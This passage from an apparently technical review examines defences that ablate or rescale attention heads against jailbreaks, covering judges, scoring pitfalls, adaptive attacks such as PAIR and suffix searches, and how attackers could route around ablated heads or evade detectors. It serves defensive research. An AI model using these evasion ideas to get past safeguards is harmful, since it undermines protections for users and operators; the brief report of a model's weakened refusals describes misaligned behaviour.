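The advice about citing and ranking comes from Ma and Okazaki's training experiment. Training Llama against the answers it gave with its retrieval heads masked raised its score for citing sources at 128,000 tokens from 3.09 to 5.25, and its score for ranking passages from 13.73 to 18.16. Simple recall barely changed, from 95.1 to 95.4. This evidence is indirect because they measured the gains from training, not the losses from masking.

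Developers should score the last two tests by exact match, because small errors add up. If a model copies each token correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will copy a ten-token identifier correctly about 90% of the time, and 20 such identifiers in a row only about 13% of the time. Exact match also catches paraphrases, which matters because a paraphrased file path points to the wrong file or to none. Llama-3-8B paraphrased a short program when Feucht and colleagues ablated its token-copying heads.

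### Safety rules also come from the context

Removing copying heads could also weaken safeguards that a developer puts in the prompt. For example, a developer might use the system prompt to instruct a pharmacy's chatbot never to recommend doses for children. Only attention heads can carry that rule from the start of the prompt to the point where the model writes its answer. If the rule includes exact wording, such as a telephone number to give in an emergency, copying heads probably help the model reproduce it.

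Llama-2-7B's default system prompt kept the model from complying with most harmful requests even after Arditi and colleagues had ablated its refusal direction. An ablation that prevented heads from reading the system prompt might remove this remaining protection.

The same risk applies to defences that use examples. SafeEnd, for instance, works only if the model reads the added refusal. Removing heads that fetch answers might also remove a way of withholding them, like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Bayram tested whether models still followed safety rules with their retrieval heads masked, so the size of this risk is unknown.

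Damage to copying is itself a safety problem, because an agent that miscopies its context might delete the wrong file or send money to the wrong account even when nobody is attacking it.

### Comparing prevented harm with spoiled answers

Jailbreak attempts are probably rare compared with ordinary requests, so even a small loss of usefulness can outweigh a real gain in safety. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are jailbreak attempts. Suppose also that removing copying heads lowers attack success to 11.2% from 16.0%, the rate that Deng and colleagues measured for their jailbreak on one set of requests in Llama-2-7B. The removal would then prevent

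$$100 \times (0.160 - 0.112) = 4.8$$

harmful answers. If it also broke 1% of the other 999,900 requests, it would spoil about 10,000 harmless answers, or roughly 2,100 for every harmful answer prevented. The drop to 11.2%, the 1% and the number of attacks are all assumptions. With 10,000 attempts in the million, the same defence would prevent 480 harmful answers and spoil 9,900 harmless ones, a ratio of about 21 to one.

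Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how serious the harms are as well as on these ratios. A spoiled answer may waste a minute of someone's time, while a harmful one could help someone build a weapon, so a developer might reasonably accept thousands of spoiled answers to prevent one of the worst cases. But many of the requests in standard jailbreak tests are for things like insulting emails, and blocking one of those would not justify spoiling thousands of answers.

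A better option is for the developer to remove the heads only when a detector flags a request as a jailbreak attempt. Suppose the detector catches 90% of jailbreak attempts and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests. Removing the heads on flagged requests would then prevent about 4.3 harmful answers. It would affect about 1,000 harmless requests and, at the same 1% rate, spoil only ten of the answers. The developer could therefore use a much stronger ablation, since even one that spoiled 30% of the affected answers would spoil only 300.

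A developer with such a detector could instead refuse every request it flags. In the same example, that would prevent 14.4 harmful answers, more than three times as many, but it would also mean refusing all 1,000 harmless requests. Removing heads is worthwhile only if it stops most of the flagged attacks and the model still answers most of those harmless requests well.

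## How these defences have been tested against attackers

An attacker whose prompt fails can try another, so a low attack success rate is reassuring only if the test included the prompts attackers would try next. Most tests of head-level defences have used a fixed set of attacks. A literature search found only one test, by Obidov and colleagues, in which the attacker could respond to the defence.

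### How a defence gets its score

To test a defence, a researcher takes a set of harmful requests, applies one or more jailbreaks to each, and gives the resulting prompts to the model with and without the defence. A judge, usually another language model, classifies each answer as harmful or harmless. The researcher then measures over-refusal and checks general ability with a benchmark such as MMLU. Each of these choices can make a defence look better than it is.

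A test that looks for refusal phrases will pass a model that apologises and then gives the harmful answer, and fail one that declines in unusual words. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, a study of how models refuse, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) instead used a classifier that recognises harmful answers, partly because a list of phrases can't cover every refusal.

Even with better judges, the results depend on what score the researcher counts as a successful attack. *ASGuard* uses a judge that rates answers from 1 to 10, and counts only a 10 as a success. The same lenient threshold applies to the undefended model, but a defence that only made harmful answers slightly vaguer would still appear to stop them.

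Judges also make mistakes. Obidov and colleagues used WildGuard, a safety classifier, to judge answers and compared its verdicts with those of a person who didn't know which defence was in use. The two disagreed on 7 of 180 answers to harmful prompts, or 3.9%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the two defences that rejected the most attacks differed by less than one percentage point, so their ranking is unreliable.

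How much of the answer a test covers also matters, because a model may begin by refusing and later drift into harmful content. Deng and colleagues judged only the first 32 tokens, or roughly 25 words. For this reason, *JailbreakScope*, by He, Wang and colleagues, followed models' internal states through the whole answer. Such drift is a particular concern for AttentionSwitch, which scales heads only while the model reads the prompt. While the model writes, its heads run normally, so the defence acts only through what the model stored earlier. The timing tests stopped at 128 tokens, too short to show whether the effect lasts through a long answer.

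A defence usually does best against the attack that its designers used to build it. ASGuard used the same 100 harmful requests to find the heads, train the scaling and measure success against the past-tense jailbreak. The test therefore included no new underlying requests, though the rewordings could differ.

An "unseen" attack may also closely resemble one used in training. AttentionSwitch's training included one attack that searches for a string of tokens, and five of the six attacks used only in testing search in much the same way. In the sixth, PAIR, another model repeatedly rewrites the request.

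With AttentionSwitch, DeepSeek-7B rejected 92.1% of attacks overall but only 72.8% of jailbreaks written by people. The overall rate therefore overstates the protection against an attacker, who would choose the human-written jailbreaks.

### Scores that reward the wrong model

Some formulas give a good score to a bad model. Deng and colleagues rank defences by an overall score that averages four percentages:

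$$\text{Overall} = \tfrac14\big[(100 - \text{ASR}_1) + (100 - \text{ASR}_2) + \text{MMLU} + \text{IFEval}\big]$$

$\text{ASR}_1$ and $\text{ASR}_2$ are the attack success rates on two sets of requests. The undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat scores 48.7. A version that refused every request would have attack success rates of zero and an IFEval score close to zero. Its MMLU score could stay at 47.1, because testers often read the model's choice from the probabilities of the four answer letters, without having it write anything. This useless model would score about 61.8, far above the original and only slightly below the 64.2 of Deng and colleagues' steered model.

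*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* measures prefill attacks by the extra compliance they cause:

$$\text{PAR} = P(\text{comply} \mid \text{request and opening}) - P(\text{comply} \mid \text{request alone})$$

This measure isolates the effect of the supplied opening, but a model that complied with every harmful request, with or without an opening, would get the best possible score, zero. The measure is safe to use only alongside the compliance rate for plain requests.

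Results from different papers are hard to compare even when the model is the same. Undefended Llama-3.1-8B refused 28.9% of the harmless requests in ASGuard's over-refusal set and 7.6% of those in the set that Obidov and colleagues used. Its MMLU score was 68.2 in one paper and 53.1 in the other. A reader can compare a defence with the baseline in its own paper, but not with results from another paper.

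Small test sets leave room for luck as well. If none of $n$ independent attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

with 95% confidence. For 100 requests that is about 3%, and for 235 it is about 1.3%. Even this limit applies only to attacks like those in the test.

### What the head-level tests included

| | Deng and colleagues | *ASGuard* | Obidov and colleagues |
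|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks used to build the defence | One, which begins the answer | Past-tense rewording, with separate versions for two other attacks | Plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and one suffix search |
| Attacks used only in testing | None | Two, on Llama only | Six |
| Judge | GPT-4, success or failure | GPT-4.1, only 10 out of 10 counts | WildGuard, with a human check |
| Longest answer | 32 tokens | Not stated | 128 tokens in timing tests |
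| Over-refusal test | None | Yes | Yes |
| Ability tests | MMLU, IFEval | MMLU | MMLU, 500 ordinary requests |
| Models | Two, 7 billion parameters | Four, 7 to 9 billion | Five, 7 to 27 billion |
| Attacker could respond to the defence | No | None described | Yes, in two attacks |

Li, Jiang and Wei acknowledge that *DETAM* (2025), which redirects where sensitive heads attend, was also tested mainly on a limited set of attack prompts. They found that changing more heads inevitably affects the model's ability to write, especially in models without safety training.

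Most of these models are small by current standards. *ASGuard* warns that still smaller ones, such as Phi-3-mini, are too sensitive to tolerate changes to individual heads, and that models with a different design or training history may organise their computation differently. A defence that works at 8 billion parameters may therefore fail on smaller or larger models, and the heads have to be found again for every model.

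### Attackers who respond to the defence

In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker knows about the defence and searches for prompts that defeat it. Security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once someone learns the secret. The attacker tries some prompts on the defended model, scores the answers, uses the best prompts to propose more, and repeats. Some attackers can read the model's parameters, some see only its output probabilities, and some see only its answers.

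Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, broke 12 published defences, with attack success rates above 90% for most of them. The original papers had mostly reported rates near zero. None of the 12 works by changing selected attention heads. The closest is Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to divert its internal representations when they become harmful.

Obidov and colleagues ran two adaptive attacks on head-level defences. One used the defended model's parameters to search for a suffix, and the other, PAIR, rewrote each request in response to the model's answers. They trained each defence on 15 plain harmful requests and 15 harmless ones.

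They also tested AttentionSwitch, with the same training, on fixed prompts from both attacks, so readers can see how much the attacker gained by adapting. The table shows the percentage of PAIR's attacks that each model failed to reject.

| Model | No defence | AttentionSwitch, fixed prompts | AttentionSwitch, adaptive | ASGuard, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5% | 1.7% | 21.7% | 31.1% |
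| DeepSeek-7B | 62.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 61.3% |
| OpenChat-3.5-7B | 69.8% | 10.6% | 24.7% | 48.5% |
| Vicuna-13B | 52.8% | 0.9% | 7.7% | 53.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 42.1% | 2.6% | 10.6% | 30.2% |

When attackers adapted to AttentionSwitch, the average share of PAIR attacks that got past it rose from 6.2% to 18.5%, and the share for the suffix search rose from 4.4% to 11.1%. The defence still helped a good deal, since the averages without it were 51.1% and 30.5%. On Llama, AttentionSwitch seemed to almost eliminate the attack when the prompts were fixed, but the improvement was only about seven points when the attacker could respond, a difference that chance could produce with 235 requests.

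ASGuard gave no measurable protection against adaptive PAIR in three of the five models. However, it again had very little training data, and this result doesn't show how well it would defend against an adaptive past-tense attack.

Stronger attackers would probably do better against both defences. Obidov and colleagues reran two general-purpose attacks on the defended models, a practice Nasr and colleagues criticise because such attacks are not adapted to the particular defence. AttentionSwitch's scaling depends on the prompt, so an attacker who knew this could look for prompts that leave the important heads unchanged. Under the threat model, attackers can also send only prompts and cannot supply the start of the answer.

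### Why removing heads may move the weakness

Ablation makes the same change on every prompt, so an attacker can search for prompts that don't need the missing heads. Suppose a model complies with prompt $x$ when

$$m(x) = c(x) + r(x) > 0$$

where $c(x)$ is the copying heads' contribution and $r(x)$ is everything else. For one jailbreak, $c$ is 5 and $r$ is −2, so the total is 3 and the attack works. For another, $c$ and $r$ are both 1, and it works less strongly. Removing the copying heads leaves −2 for the first attack, which now fails, and 1 for the second, which still succeeds. A test that included only the first would report a complete cure.

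Real models can also compensate when heads are suppressed. After applying ASGuard to Llama-3.1-8B, its developers again traced which heads were linked to the past-tense jailbreak. Ten of the 11 original heads were no longer on the list, and two new ones had appeared. Both had previously been involved in successful and failed attacks alike. Successful attacks had become much rarer, so this doesn't prove that the weakness moved to those two heads. But the attacks that still worked no longer seemed to depend on the heads ASGuard had targeted, so continuing to suppress the original list would probably not stop them.

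Prakash and colleagues found clearer signs of backups in refusal itself. They split the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into features and searched for sets whose removal made the models answer harmful requests. Llama's set had 110 features, but 77 of them were inactive on the prompts where they were supposed to matter. Removing only the active ones reduced the number of successful jailbreaks from about 600 to 372, out of 861 requests, which suggests that the inactive features act as backups. In Gemma, where 1,656 of 2,538 features were inactive, the number fell from about 280 to 103.

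Prakash and colleagues conclude that inactive features switch on when the active ones are removed, and that this restores the refusal. Some of these features might instead be inactive on the prompt but active while the model writes its answer, in which case they would not be compensating for the removed ones. Either way, a list of components active in the intact model is incomplete. Copying heads also have backups, so a jailbreak could recover from an ablation much as refusal does here.

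Training meant to fix one behaviour can also make another worse. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* reports an attempt to stop a Gemma model from showing frustration after a user repeatedly rejected its answers. The methods that stabilised its internal activations made the frustration worse and also weakened its refusals of harmful requests. A test of frustration alone would have missed the weakened refusals.

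### Whether different jailbreaks share a weakness

The evidence suggests that jailbreaks depend on some of the same internal features but not all, so a defence against one may not protect against the rest. *JailbreakScope* reports that jailbreaks in general weaken refusal and strengthen agreement, but the Llama-2-7B results in *JailbreakLens* only partly support this pattern. *JailbreakScope* also describes earlier work by Kirch and colleagues, who found that jailbreaks cause a common shift in a model's representations, along with patterns specific to each type of attack.

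AttentionSwitch offers more practical evidence. After training on plain harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, it rejected an average of 96.4% of attacks across the five models, compared with 96.6% after training on three kinds of harmful prompt. It could not have learned how jailbreaks work from the plain requests, so it presumably learned to respond to signs of harm that remain when someone disguises the request. The attacks may still defeat refusal in different ways, as ASGuard's barely overlapping lists of heads suggest.

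A defence based on copying heads targets the way an attack works rather than the harm in the request, so there is less reason to expect it to work against other kinds of attack.

### Reading activations without changing them

A developer can also leave every head in place and use the model's activations to detect an attack. The simplest detector is a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations from harmful and harmless prompts. If the probe flags a prompt, the software can refuse it or send it to a stricter system. The model handles all other prompts as before, so its ability to copy is unaffected. The drawback is that the probe also flags some harmless prompts.

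Jailbreaks may fool a probe, since some disguised requests looked harmless to similar classifiers at every layer of Llama-2-7B. The training-free detector in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* may cope better, because it combines many components and can use the signals of harm that persist when a jailbreak succeeds. The paper reports strong adversarial robustness, but the attacks used in its analysis of heads were designed only to change the model's answer. An attacker who searches for prompts that also evade the detector would be harder to defend against.

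Evading a detector is harder than getting around an ablation, which only requires finding another route to a harmful answer. To evade a detector, the prompt must produce the harmful answer while keeping the signs of harm low, and the model may need to represent the request accurately to answer it. Neither defence helps much once an attacker has downloaded the model, because the attacker can run it without the detector or retrain it to make up for the ablated heads.

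### A minimum test for removing copying heads

A convincing test of this defence would need at least these steps:

1. Fix the heads and the ablation method before running any jailbreak from the test set, and prepare a control model with matched random heads removed.
2. Test many-shot jailbreaks at several lengths, prefill jailbreaks, optimised suffixes and rewording. Use requests that played no part in the design, and report each attack separately. With 300 requests per attack, zero successes would put the likely limit near 1%.
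3. Let the models finish their answers. Use a judge that looks for harmful content, and have people who don't know which model wrote each answer check a sample from every condition.
4. Measure refusal of plain harmful requests, over-refusal, copying, and learning from long sets of harmless examples.
5. Run the attack searches again on the intact, ablated and control models, with the same budget for each. At least one attacker should know which heads are missing and design the search around that.
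6. Trace any attacks that still succeed, to find out whether other heads have taken over.
7. Repeat everything in several model families and sizes, including a model that reasons before answering.
8. Compare the result with cheaper defences, such as a detector or a single example of refusal after the user's request. If one of these stops as many adaptive attacks with less damage, the developer has no reason to remove the heads.
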